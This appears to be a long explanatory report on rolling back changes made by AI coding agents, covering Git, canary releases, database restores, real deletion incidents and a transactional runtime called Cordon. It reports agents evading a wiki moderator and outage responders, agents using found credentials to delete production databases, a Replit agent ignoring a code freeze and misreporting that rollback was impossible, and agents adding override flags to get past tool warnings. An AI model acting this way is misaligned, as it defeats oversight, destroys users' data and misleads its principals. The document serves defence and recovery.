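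Something similar happened on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had attributed more than 15,000 edits there to AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Willison, summarising the researchers' timeline, writes that a moderator cleaned up the first pages on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 more edits within a week, and on 19 June they began creating backup copies of pages that the moderator might delete. The moderator could remove pages but had no control over the agents. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

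Rebuilding a service did not keep agents out at OpenAI either. After the early July outage, responders brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and closed one of the routes the agents had used. The agents were using the service to reach the internet again by 8 July, 11 days before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

A team that cannot find or halt an agent can still block writes to the system the agent is changing, for example by making the database read-only. This also stops legitimate work, but it gives the team a stable state to restore from.

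## Rolling back code, configuration and infrastructure

Once the agent has stopped, its code changes are usually the easiest to reverse, because programmers already keep the old versions. Reversing a change is harder when the code is running in a live service, and harder still when the change affects the servers and databases the service runs on.

### In the developer's workspace

Git saves a set of edits as a commit and offers two main ways to undo commits. `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one and leaves later work in place. `git reset` moves a branch back to an earlier commit and drops the later ones from it. With `--hard`, it also overwrites uncommitted edits in the workspace. Reset suits an agent's private branch. Teams normally use revert on a shared branch because, after a reset, colleagues still have copies of the dropped commits and may bring them back the next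 time they upload their work.

Both commands work better if the agent commits after every step. An engineer who finds that the agent went wrong at its seventh step can then return to the sixth without losing the earlier work. Git compares files, so it detects a change whether the agent made it with an editor or a shell command. But it skips any files the team has configured it to ignore, which often include passwords and local settings, and it keeps no record of databases or cloud servers.

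Some coding agents have an undo feature of their own. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, saves a checkpoint at every prompt the user sends. Its rewind command can restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that the command misses:

| Change | Does rewind restore it? |
|---|---|
| Edit made with Claude Code's own file tools | Yes |
| File changed, moved or deleted by a shell command | No |
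| Edit by a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts) | Usually not |
| Edit by a person or by another session | Usually not, unless this session edited the same file |
| File that the project reaches through a symbolic or hard link | No, rewind skips it and shows a warning |

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

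The gap for shell commands matters most because agents do much of their work in the shell. More than one product has this gap. Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, a guide for developers building their own agents with the company's toolkit, states that tracking covers only three editing tools. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives the same warning about shell commands for a different coding agent.

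Suppose an agent edits a settings file and then runs a script that changes a database. A rewind restores the settings file but not the database. If the user rewinds the conversation too, the agent may run the script again, just as the shop's restored agent might repeat the billing job.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev that has two undo mechanisms. The simpler one lists the last 50 file operations the agent performed with its own file tools. The fuller one takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files and stores it in a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's. To undo a step, OpenDev compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ. This can reverse changes made by shell commands inside the project, but it can therefore also overwrite edits a person made after the snapshot.

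### Putting an earlier release back

Reverting a commit corrects the repository but not the program that customers are using. To correct the program, the team has to deploy something. The usual method is to redeploy the last good version:

1. Freeze other releases and identify the last version that ran without the fault.
2. Fetch the package the team built for that version, rather than building it again, because a new build may pull in newer libraries.
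3. Install it on a few servers, check the symptom that raised the alarm, and continue in batches.
4. Revert the faulty commit in the repository, or the next release will bring the fault back.

The third step can take hours in a large system. In October 2025 a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the network through which Microsoft delivers its own and its customers' web traffic. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, Microsoft noticed the problem within 20 minutes, blocked all further configuration changes and went back to the last configuration known to work. Manual recovery began at 18:45 UTC and the outage ended by midnight. Microsoft reloaded the old configuration in phases to avoid overloading servers as they returned.

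A team can avoid the wait by keeping two complete environments, a setup called blue-green deployment. Customers use the blue environment while the team installs the new version on green. The team then switches traffic to green and leaves blue running. If green fails, the team switches traffic back to blue, which takes seconds or minutes. This requires roughly twice as many servers while both environments are running. The two environments also usually share one database, so switching back does not undo changes green has already made to the data.

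A feature flag is a setting that a program reads to decide whether to run a piece of code, so turning it off disables a single feature without a new release. Somebody has to add the flag before anything goes wrong, and it controls only the code behind it. If an agent adds a discount feature behind a flag but also rewrites a shared price calculation, turning off the flag removes the discount and leaves the rewritten calculation in use. Teams should therefore test a release with its flags off as well as on.

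### A canary release with numbers

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. The deployment system compares the two and switches back automatically if the new version breaks a rule.

Suppose the shop handles 12,000 checkouts an hour, each by a different customer, and about 1% fail for ordinary reasons such as declined cards. An agent's new checkout code fails 20% of the time. The team sends it 5% of the traffic, or 10 checkouts a minute, and sets a rule to return all traffic to the old version if more than 5% of the canary's checkouts fail over ten minutes.

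In the first ten minutes, 100 customers reach the new code and about 20 cannot pay, which triggers the rule. Switching the traffic takes another minute, during which about 2 more customers fail, so the release affects about 22 people. If the team had released the code to everyone, about 440 customers would have been unable to pay in the same 11 minutes.

Smaller faults are harder to catch. Code that fails 3% of the time will usually pass the 5% rule, and after a full release it would cause about 240 extra failed checkouts an hour. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch this fault in about 58% of ten-minute windows, but it would also reject a healthy release in about 8%. Waiting an hour makes the 2% rule more accurate because the canary handles 600 checkouts in that time. The rule would then catch the fault about 91% of the time and reject a healthy release less than 1% of the time, but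 the fault would prevent about 12 additional customers from paying during that hour.

Sending only 5% of traffic to the new version limits the harm if the harm is confined to that traffic. If the agent's release also deletes a column from the shared database, every customer loses that data, including the 95% on the old version. A rule based on failed checkouts also won't detect orders that go through at the wrong price.

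The same fault that causes a bad release can also break automatic rollback. In 2020, Microsoft was updating the service that handles Office 365 logins. It normally released such updates over several days through five successive groups, or rings, starting with one that held no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that a bug in the deployment system sent the update to every ring at once. Microsoft tried an automatic rollback within minutes, but the same bug had corrupted the records that the rollback tool needed, so engineers had to reverse the update by hand. A team whose agents can edit the deployment system faces a similar risk, since one bad edit could break both the release and the rollback.

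### When the old code cannot read the new data

A code rollback is unsafe if the new version has made the data incompatible with the old version. Suppose an agent renames the customer table's `phone` column to `contact_phone` and updates the code to match, all in one release. The release has an unrelated fault, so the team redeploys the old version. That version still queries `phone`, so every page that shows a customer now fails, and the outage is worse than before the rollback.

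The same thing can happen without a renamed column. If the new version saves orders with a status of "part-refunded", the old version may crash when it reads a status it wasn't written to handle. It can also fail on queued messages or cached files that the new version wrote.

The standard remedy is to expand and then contract. The team adds the new structure beside the old one, moves the code across in several releases, and removes the old structure last. For the phone column, the releases would go like this:

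| Stage | What the code does | Is it safe to go back one stage? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | Reads and writes the old column | Yes, the new column is still unused |
| 2. Write to both columns, then copy the existing numbers across | Reads the old column | Yes, but the team must repeat the copying before it tries again |
| 3. Switch reading to the new column | Still writes to both | Yes, the old column is up to date |
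| 4. Stop writing to the old column | Reads and writes the new column | Yes, stage 3 also reads the new column |
| 5. Delete the old column | Reads and writes the new column | Only after restoring the column |

Going back two stages is riskier. Code from stage 2 reads the old column, which has been out of date since stage 4 began. A team should therefore wait longer between stages than it expects a fault to stay hidden, and should decide on the deletion separately. An agent that makes the whole change in one pull request (a set of commits that others can review before it joins the main code) removes all these stopping points, even if every test passes.

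In its guidance on rollback safety, Amazon Web Services splits a change of data format into two releases. The first, called Prepare, can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, Activate, starts writing the new format. If Activate fails, the team returns to Prepare, which can read whatever Activate wrote. Amazon also recommends testing the rollback by installing the new version in a test environment, letting it write data, then going back to the old version and checking that it still works. An ordinary test suite would miss the renamed column because it only runs the new code against the new table.

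### Infrastructure described in files

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to create them, a practice known as infrastructure as code. The tool compares the files with its record of what exists and with the live system, lists the changes needed to make the system match the files, and then makes them. To roll back, the team restores the earlier files in Git and runs the tool again.

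This method recreates resources but not the data they held. If an agent removes the customer database from the files and applies the change, restoring the files produces a new database with the right name, size and settings but no customer records. The team has to recover the data separately from a backup. The new database may also have a different network address, so programs that stored the old address will fail to connect to it.

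Reapplying the old files can destroy data. Cloud providers do not allow some settings to change on a running resource, so the tool deletes the resource and creates another. Suppose an agent creates a replacement database in a different region, moves the data there and deletes the original. When the team restores the old region in the files, the tool may plan to delete the only database that holds customers' records. Someone should check the plan for any deletions or replacements before applying it. Terraform also has a setting that stops it from deleting a chosen resource, although an agent that can edit the files can remove the setting.

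Rollback is further complicated by drift, which occurs when someone changes the live system directly without updating the files that define it. Suppose the files specify four web servers, and an engineer raises the number to ten by hand for a sale. That evening an agent edits a timeout in the files and breaks the checkout. The team restores the files and reapplies them, which fixes the timeout but also removes six servers, because the files still specify four. If the ten servers were running at 60% of capacity, the same load would be 150% of the remaining four servers' capacity.

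An agent with a cloud password can cause drift too. If it opens a firewall port with a shell command, there is no Git commit to revert. The tool will find the open port if the files describe that firewall, and applying the unchanged files will close it. But if the agent creates a new server this way, the tool has no record of it and leaves it running, so the team has to search the cloud provider's log to find it. Teams can reduce these surprises by regularly comparing the files with the live system and by allowing agents to change infrastructure only through the files.

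### When the fault is old

Engineers start with the latest change because it is the most likely cause, but a fault can go unnoticed for months until conditions expose it. The usual rollback tools are poorly suited to such faults, as an outage at Microsoft on 12 and 13 November 2026 shows.

In July, Microsoft released a fix for the gateway servers that carry traffic to its Microsoft 365 services, including Exchange Online, its e-mail service. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the update went through the normal staged release over several weeks and caused no problems for more than three months. But it contained a bug that made processes queue for the same locked resource under heavy load. Microsoft had run its load tests on older machines with fewer processor cores, where the bug was less likely to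 appear.

On 12 November about 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service when Teams, the company's chat program, moved its traffic onto the same gateway. Servers began to fail at the busiest time of the US day. Traffic moved to the remaining servers, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

Undoing the most recent change would not have removed the bug. Microsoft received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC and took three hours to establish that the system was short of servers rather than receiving unusually many requests. Engineers restarted machines, but these failed again as soon as traffic returned. Microsoft first partially reversed the July change at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the alert, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the later post-incident report.

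Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote that the company's normal rollback, staged-release controls and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change several months old. The previous week's version also contained the bug, and a version from June would presumably have lacked three months of other improvements. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that engineers instead built a forward fix, a new update that returned the affected code to its earlier state.

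Installing that update was also slow. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. They worked on large blocks of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) puts the main outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. Exchange Online extended its retry period for undelivered email from 24 to 48 hours, and Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

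IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents played no part in its Outlook outage. The case is still relevant to teams that use agents, because a canary release can reveal only the faults that appear under the conditions at the time, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to make its failure zones smaller and change how it redistributes traffic. Those measures would limit the damage from a fault that nobody found in advance.

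Engineers can find an old fault in code with `git bisect`, which tests a commit halfway through the history, discards the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeats. If a team and its agents merge 50 commits a day, bisection can search 100 days of history, or 5,000 commits, in at most 13 tests. But each commit it visits has to run, and the engineers need a test that reproduces the failure. Reproducing Microsoft's bug would have required heavy traffic on machines with many cores.

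### Many commits built on one another

Suppose an agent makes 30 commits in an afternoon. The fifth changes how the program stores prices, and 12 later commits use the new format. If an engineer reverts only the fifth, Git may report a conflict because later commits edited the same lines. Or it may report no conflict and leave a broken program, because Git compares text and does not check whether one function depends on another. The engineer can revert all 13 commits in reverse order, which may discard good work from the later 12, or fix forward by correcting the problem in a new commit.

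Reverting one early commit is a selective undo, as in the phone-number example, but it is harder because dependencies in code are harder to see. *Baseline* (2025), a design for tracking changes to data, explains that a tool cannot simply delete an old change from the history, because later changes may depend on it and collaborators already have the existing history. The tool has to add a new change that undoes the old one and that collaborators can receive like any other.

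How an agent divides its work into commits affects how much good work a team loses when it reverts a bad change. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that one large commit and a series of small ones can contain identical edits but behave differently when someone reverts part of them or searches for a fault. Many teams combine a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which makes the whole request easy to revert but mixes its good and bad parts.

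Small commits help only if the program runs after each one. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RucTangle, a tool in which an agent splits a large patch into a sequence of such commits. It produced a median of 8 commits per patch, compared with 5 and 6 for two other tools. Runnable commits make bisection possible, but later commits can still depend on earlier ones.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects to find later pull requests that fixed faults the originals had introduced. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing such a fix. Difficult tasks probably need both more commits and more fixes, so the result does not show that using fewer commits would prevent faults. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes,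 so a repair often adds more agent-written code to what a team might later want to revert.

### How often developers revert agents' code

In *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit that reversed earlier work. The share ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. These figures count commits inside the pull requests, so they can include mistakes that someone corrected before the code was merged, and they do not measure the rate of failed releases.

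Oukay and colleagues classified 500 reverting commits by hand. The most common cause was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), slightly ahead of code that gave wrong results (22.13%). Poor code quality accounted for 17.71% and problems with dependencies, the outside libraries a program uses, for 12.47%. The most common cause also makes reverting harder, because when an agent changes more than the task required, the team has more to sort through.

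Comparisons with human developers do not show that agents' work is generally reverted more often. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. The agents studied did a disproportionate amount of maintenance and bug fixing, which may carry different risks from other work. Greptile, which sells code review software, reports April rates in its *Agent leaderboard* (2026) of 1.19 reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 2.72 for humans and 3.50 for the agent Devin. The human rate is about six times higher in the first source than in the second, partly because one counts commits and the other pull requests, so comparisons between the two sources mean little.

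A low revert rate can also hide faults that teams repair by fixing forward. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' merged requests and 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of these fixes came in the first week.

Results of this kind depend heavily on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code and measured how soon someone modified them, which includes more than reverts. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's lines appeared to change sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 analyses. Lines in one project often change together, and when the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a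 difference. In nearly all the analyses of code from agents that people supervised more closely, mostly Copilot, the code appeared to stay unmodified for longer than human code.

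## Restoring data an agent has deleted or corrupted

Git keeps every committed version of a program's code, but most databases keep only the current value of each record. If an agent deletes a table, the team can recover it only from an earlier copy or log that the agent did not also destroy.

Two measures describe how well a restore went. The recovery point is the latest moment to which the team can return the data, and the team loses any changes made after it. The recovery time is how long the service stays down or incomplete. If a shop copies its database at 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 14:00, the shop loses 12 hours of data. If loading the copy takes three hours, the recovery time is three hours plus the time it took to notice the deletion.

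### Snapshots

A snapshot records the contents of a database's disk at one moment. Most snapshot systems use copy-on-write, in which the snapshot and the live disk share blocks of data, and the system stores a second version of a block only when that block changes. A new snapshot therefore takes up almost no space.

Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, keeps daily snapshots for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. According to Railway's *Backups*, a restore takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The company charges only for the data unique to each snapshot.

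Corruption can go unnoticed for longer than daily snapshots are kept. If an agent damages customer records and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily snapshot contains the damage, and the newest clean weekly snapshot could be 17 days old.

An agent can also destroy the snapshots themselves. On Railway, wiping a volume (a virtual disk) deletes all its snapshots. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) cites a similar case on Amazon's cloud, where an agent deleted a database and its snapshots.

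A team should also find out whether a restore deletes newer snapshots, because it may need one of them if it restores the wrong snapshot first. Railway's documentation is inconsistent on this. *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that a restore removes any newer backups, but the general page on backups states that they stay on the old volume.

### Point-in-time recovery

A database normally writes each change to a log before it alters its main files, so that it can recover from a crash. Point-in-time recovery keeps this log and combines it with a base backup, which is a full copy of the database. To return to a chosen moment, the system:

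1. loads the latest base backup from before that moment;
2. replays the logged changes in their original order;
3. stops at the chosen moment and opens the database for use.

Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* can restore a PostgreSQL database to a point within about the last four weeks and a MySQL database to a point within the last seven days. Customers pay for storage and for the network traffic of the uploads. Railway expects a database with steady writes to produce a few gigabytes of compressed logs a day. Restoring this way is usually slower than loading a snapshot, because the system has to copy the base backup and then replay the changes made after it.

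The team needs to know when the harm began, and can use the times in the action log to find out. On Railway, a MySQL restore stops at the start of the chosen second, so the team can recover a deleted table by choosing the second in which the agent deleted it.

Replay cannot leave out individual changes, so if staff and an agent have both been editing the data for days, the team has to either selectively undo the agent's changes or compare the restored copy with the live data.

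The window also starts only when someone turns the feature on, so a team that enables it after an accident cannot restore yesterday's data. An agent with enough access can damage the archive too. Turning the feature off for a single database deletes the archive by default, although Railway holds that change for someone to review. Each restored copy also has a credential that can write to the original database's archive, so the team should keep agents away from the copy's settings.

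### A table dropped at 14:00

Suppose that at 14:00 an agent drops a shop's returns table, which lists the goods customers are sending back. Checkout does not use this table, so the shop keeps taking three orders a minute, and nobody notices the loss until 14:20. By then 60 new orders have arrived.

The shop has a snapshot from 02:00 and an archive for point-in-time recovery. The shop received 900 orders between the snapshot and the accident. In this example, loading the snapshot takes 5 minutes, a point-in-time restore takes 30 minutes, and copying one table between databases takes 10 minutes.

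| Method | Returns data as of | Orders lost | Checkout closed | Returns table missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the snapshot over the live database | 02:00 | 960 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Return the live database to just before 14:00 | 14:00 | 60 | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restore a second database to just before 14:00 and copy the table across | 14:00 | 0 | Not at all | 60 minutes |

With the first two methods, the team has to close checkout at 14:20, because the restore would erase any order placed while it ran. The third method takes the longest but loses no orders and keeps the shop open. Railway's point-in-time recovery supports this method by building a new database while the original keeps running.

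With the third method, customers who tried to register a return while the table was missing still have to try again. The copied table also dates from 14:00, while the rest of the database is current, so the team should check for returns that refer to orders that have changed since then.

Losing even 60 orders would be serious because the customers have already paid for them. The payment company would have records of 60 charges with no matching orders in the shop's database.

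### Branches and delayed deletion

A database branch is a working copy that uses copy-on-write to share data with the original until one of them changes. Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company, can create a branch showing the data as it was at a chosen time, typically up to seven days back. A team can use a branch to look at last night's records and copy out the missing rows without waiting for a full restore.

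The branch takes little extra storage until it diverges from the original. According to a post on the website fn2, opening such a copy takes about 300 milliseconds if the database had shut down cleanly before the snapshot, or 30 seconds if it was still running and must first replay its log. But a branch is a poor backup because it depends on the same stored blocks as the original, and an agent that destroys the underlying storage destroys both.

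Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after someone asks to delete it. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes a version for volumes. The system marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and e-mails the administrators. If one of them cancels, it clears the mark and puts the volume back. Otherwise it destroys the data. Cancelling is quick because there is nothing to rebuild, and the main drawback is having to store the data for two more days.

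A grace period before deletion protects only against the command it covers. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply explained that the grace period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. An agent can also empty a database's tables without touching the volume. In *Volume data loss*, another thread on the forum, the customer's volume was healthy but the tables were empty, and Railway's support bot had no automatic backup to offer.

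A team can also miss the deadline for recovering deleted data. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody reads the warning e-mail over the weekend, the data is permanently gone before Monday.

### Backups under separate credentials

An agent cannot delete a backup if none of the passwords or tokens it can find gives access to where the backup is stored. A team can make such a backup with a logical dump, which exports the database's contents to a file that the team can load anywhere. Railway describes three kinds of PostgreSQL backup and says that only dumps stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project.

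Dumps are cheap to store. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, fourteen dumps of 100 GB each would cost $21 a month, and compression would reduce that. But a daily dump can be almost 24 hours old when the team needs it, and loading it is slow because the database has to write every record again.

This protection fails if the agent finds the second credential. In Railway's example, a scheduled job uploads the dumps to a storage area in the same project and keeps the keys in its own settings. An agent with access to the whole account could probably reach both the dumps and the keys. A team worried about this should use storage outside Railway, which the company also suggests, and give the job permission to add files but not to delete or overwrite them.

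### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found that a credential did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had stored the token there for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete production volumes.

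The agent sent Railway one request, with no confirmation step, and the database was gone nine seconds later. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but it is only the agent's own account.

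Crane loaded the old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

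Accounts differ on what the agent had been told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's statement does not mention this command. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

The accounts also differ on how much data survived. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the data from the three months since the old backup as permanently lost. It seemed to be lost when Crane wrote his post, but Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery.

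Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovered data probably came from there, though he does not say so. Other customers could not have counted on these backups. Ten days before the deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked Railway in *Volume accidentally overwritten* for a copy of a lost database. The support bot answered that the company had no snapshots beyond those a customer configures.

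Railway already delayed deletion by 48 hours when a volume was deleted through its dashboard, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. The company has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups. Crane had complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear, and promises to review it. Railway's guide to PostgreSQL backups still includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

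### Replit, July 2025

The Replit deletion happened nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes.

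The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's post reporting that the rollback had worked. The application was a demonstration but held real data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on an unfinished program was also working on live records. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told customers that this should never have been possible, according to Fortune (2025). Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that separate development and production databases were in beta testing within days.

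Replit currently does not let its agent modify the production database, though the agent can usually read a copy of it. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development one. If the agent has removed a column, publishing removes it from the live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user to approve them.

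### A production database used as scratch space, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had emptied his website's database. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), he had connected the agent directly to his production database at Supabase, a hosting service, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

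The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of the structure using a "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds each time. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead, so Prisma emptied that database and rebuilt it from outdated instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two were not recreated at all because the instructions did not include them.

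After several minutes, the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. He recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site. The site was a personal project, so the harm was small.

Madden, who wrote about the case for Prisma, confirms that the tool wipes the shadow database on every run without asking. Its documentation warns users not to enter the address of their real database. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists the same sequence of events. Both sources rely on public posts for the incident, so they are better evidence for the explanation than for the incident itself. Prisma 8, the current version, no longer uses a shadow database.

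### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, an agent doing development work could reach production data. The PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use, the Supabase developer gave the agent access, and Replit had not separated the development and production databases.

Written instructions did not prevent the deletions at PocketOS or Replit. PocketOS had project rules against destructive actions, and Lemkin's freeze on Replit existed only as messages to the agent. The tools added little protection because they accepted each request as valid. Madden describes tools whose error messages name the flag for overriding a warning, which an agent trying to finish its task may then add. He cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted.

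Lemkin and Crane also both believed for a time that they had lost more data than they had, Lemkin because he trusted the agent and Crane because he had only Railway's dashboard to go by. Neither had a recent copy of his own that he knew he could restore, and a restore drill would have revealed this. Three cases that attracted attention are not enough to estimate how often such deletions happen or how often the data is recovered.

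### Products that promise to rewind an agent

Several companies now sell rollback as a remedy for agents' mistakes. The product descriptions come from the companies themselves, so a buyer should check exactly which data a product restores and what happens to newer data.

Replit is fairly specific about this. Each of its agent's checkpoints covers the application's files, the development database and the agent's memory, and one button restores all three. It never touches the production database, which has two separate methods:

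| Method | What it restores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Files, development database and agent's memory | Leaves production data as it is |
| Point-in-time recovery | Production database, to any second within 6 hours to 28 days, depending on plan and settings | Replaces the live data, and the user cannot go forward again |
| Daily backup | Production database, from a copy up to 28 days old | Only one copy a day, and none while an unused database is archived |

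Point-in-time recovery is on by default with a seven-day window. It replaces the live data, like the second method in the returns-table example, so a shop that used it would lose the 60 new orders unless it exported them first. Restoring a daily backup also replaces the live data, but Replit keeps the replaced version, and its support staff can bring it back. Neither method changes the application's code. To return the data and code to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

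Rubrik, a backup company, promises more with Agent Rewind, which it markets as a way to trace and reverse an agent's changes. Such a product can restore only the systems that the customer connected to it before the accident. If PocketOS had bought one but not connected its Railway database, the product could not have restored that database. Even with a complete copy of the database, PocketOS would have had to correct Stripe's records separately.

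## Holding changes back until they have been checked

The recovery methods described so far start after an agent has changed a real system. A team can instead let the agent work on a copy, queue its messages and payments, and check the whole task before any of it takes effect. If the check fails, the team discards the copy and the queue and has nothing to restore. In the shop, the 40 double charges would have stayed in the queue while someone checked why a task about staging was billing customers.

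Databases have long offered a version of this called a transaction, which groups several changes so that the database either commits them all or aborts and keeps none. Most transactions last milliseconds and involve one database, but an agent's task can last minutes and also involve files, shell commands and e-mail. Several research groups have therefore built runtimes, programs that sit between an agent and its tools, to extend transactions to agents.

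### How Cordon works

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype runtime that intercepts each tool call just before it runs and assigns it to the current task's transaction.

Cordon puts changes to local files into shadow state, a private version of the agent's workspace. To run a shell command, it copies the working folder, adds the changes the agent has already made during the task, and runs the command on that copy. The agent can read its own edits, while everyone else still works with the original files. Copying makes commands slower to start in a large project.

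Actions that reach other people or services go into the effect outbox. Each entry records the destination, the contents, whether anyone has approved the action, and a key that prevents Cordon from sending it twice.

Cordon also builds a lineage graph. It assigns an identifier to every result, such as a file's contents or a command's output, and adds a link whenever a later step uses that result. The link remains even if the agent rewords the text.

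When the agent finishes, Cordon validates the file changes, the outbox, the graph and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it commits by copying the approved changes to the real workspace and releasing the approved messages. Otherwise it aborts, discarding the file changes and cancelling the messages.

Cordon uses a recovery log to handle crashes. Before committing, it writes a manifest of the changes it is about to make. If it crashes during the commit, it compares the manifest with the files and either completes the commit or rolls back. If it crashes while a command is running, a person may have to review the task, because Cordon cannot determine how much of the command ran. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

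### The commit condition

Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a transaction T as follows:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of outward effects, W the local writes and D the local deletions. C_t is the set of constraints at time t: what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and what the system's policy allows.

Cordon may commit a task only if the task as a whole meets the constraints in force at the time of the commit, every outward action is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change. A permission withdrawn halfway through the task therefore no longer counts.

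Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a transaction is valid. Chen and colleagues give nine rules that a transaction must follow. One forbids any path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another limits a person's approval to one action, destination and period of time.

### A secret in a Slack message

Suppose an agent is investigating an outage. It reads the application's logs, which contain an API key (a password that programs use), and runs commands to summarise the failures. It then writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call, but the summary in the message contains the key.

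Checking each call separately would find nothing wrong, because the agent needs the logs, the shell commands are routine, and the engineers expect a message. A filter on outgoing text might detect the key, but could miss it if a command had encoded it.

Cordon's graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. The log is known to contain a secret, so Cordon treats both the summary and the message as derived from a secret. The Slack channel is not authorized to receive such material, so validation fails while the message is still in the outbox.

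The path would be the same if the summary had left out the key, so Cordon would probably stop some harmless messages too, and someone would have to approve them.

### What the Cordon tests measured

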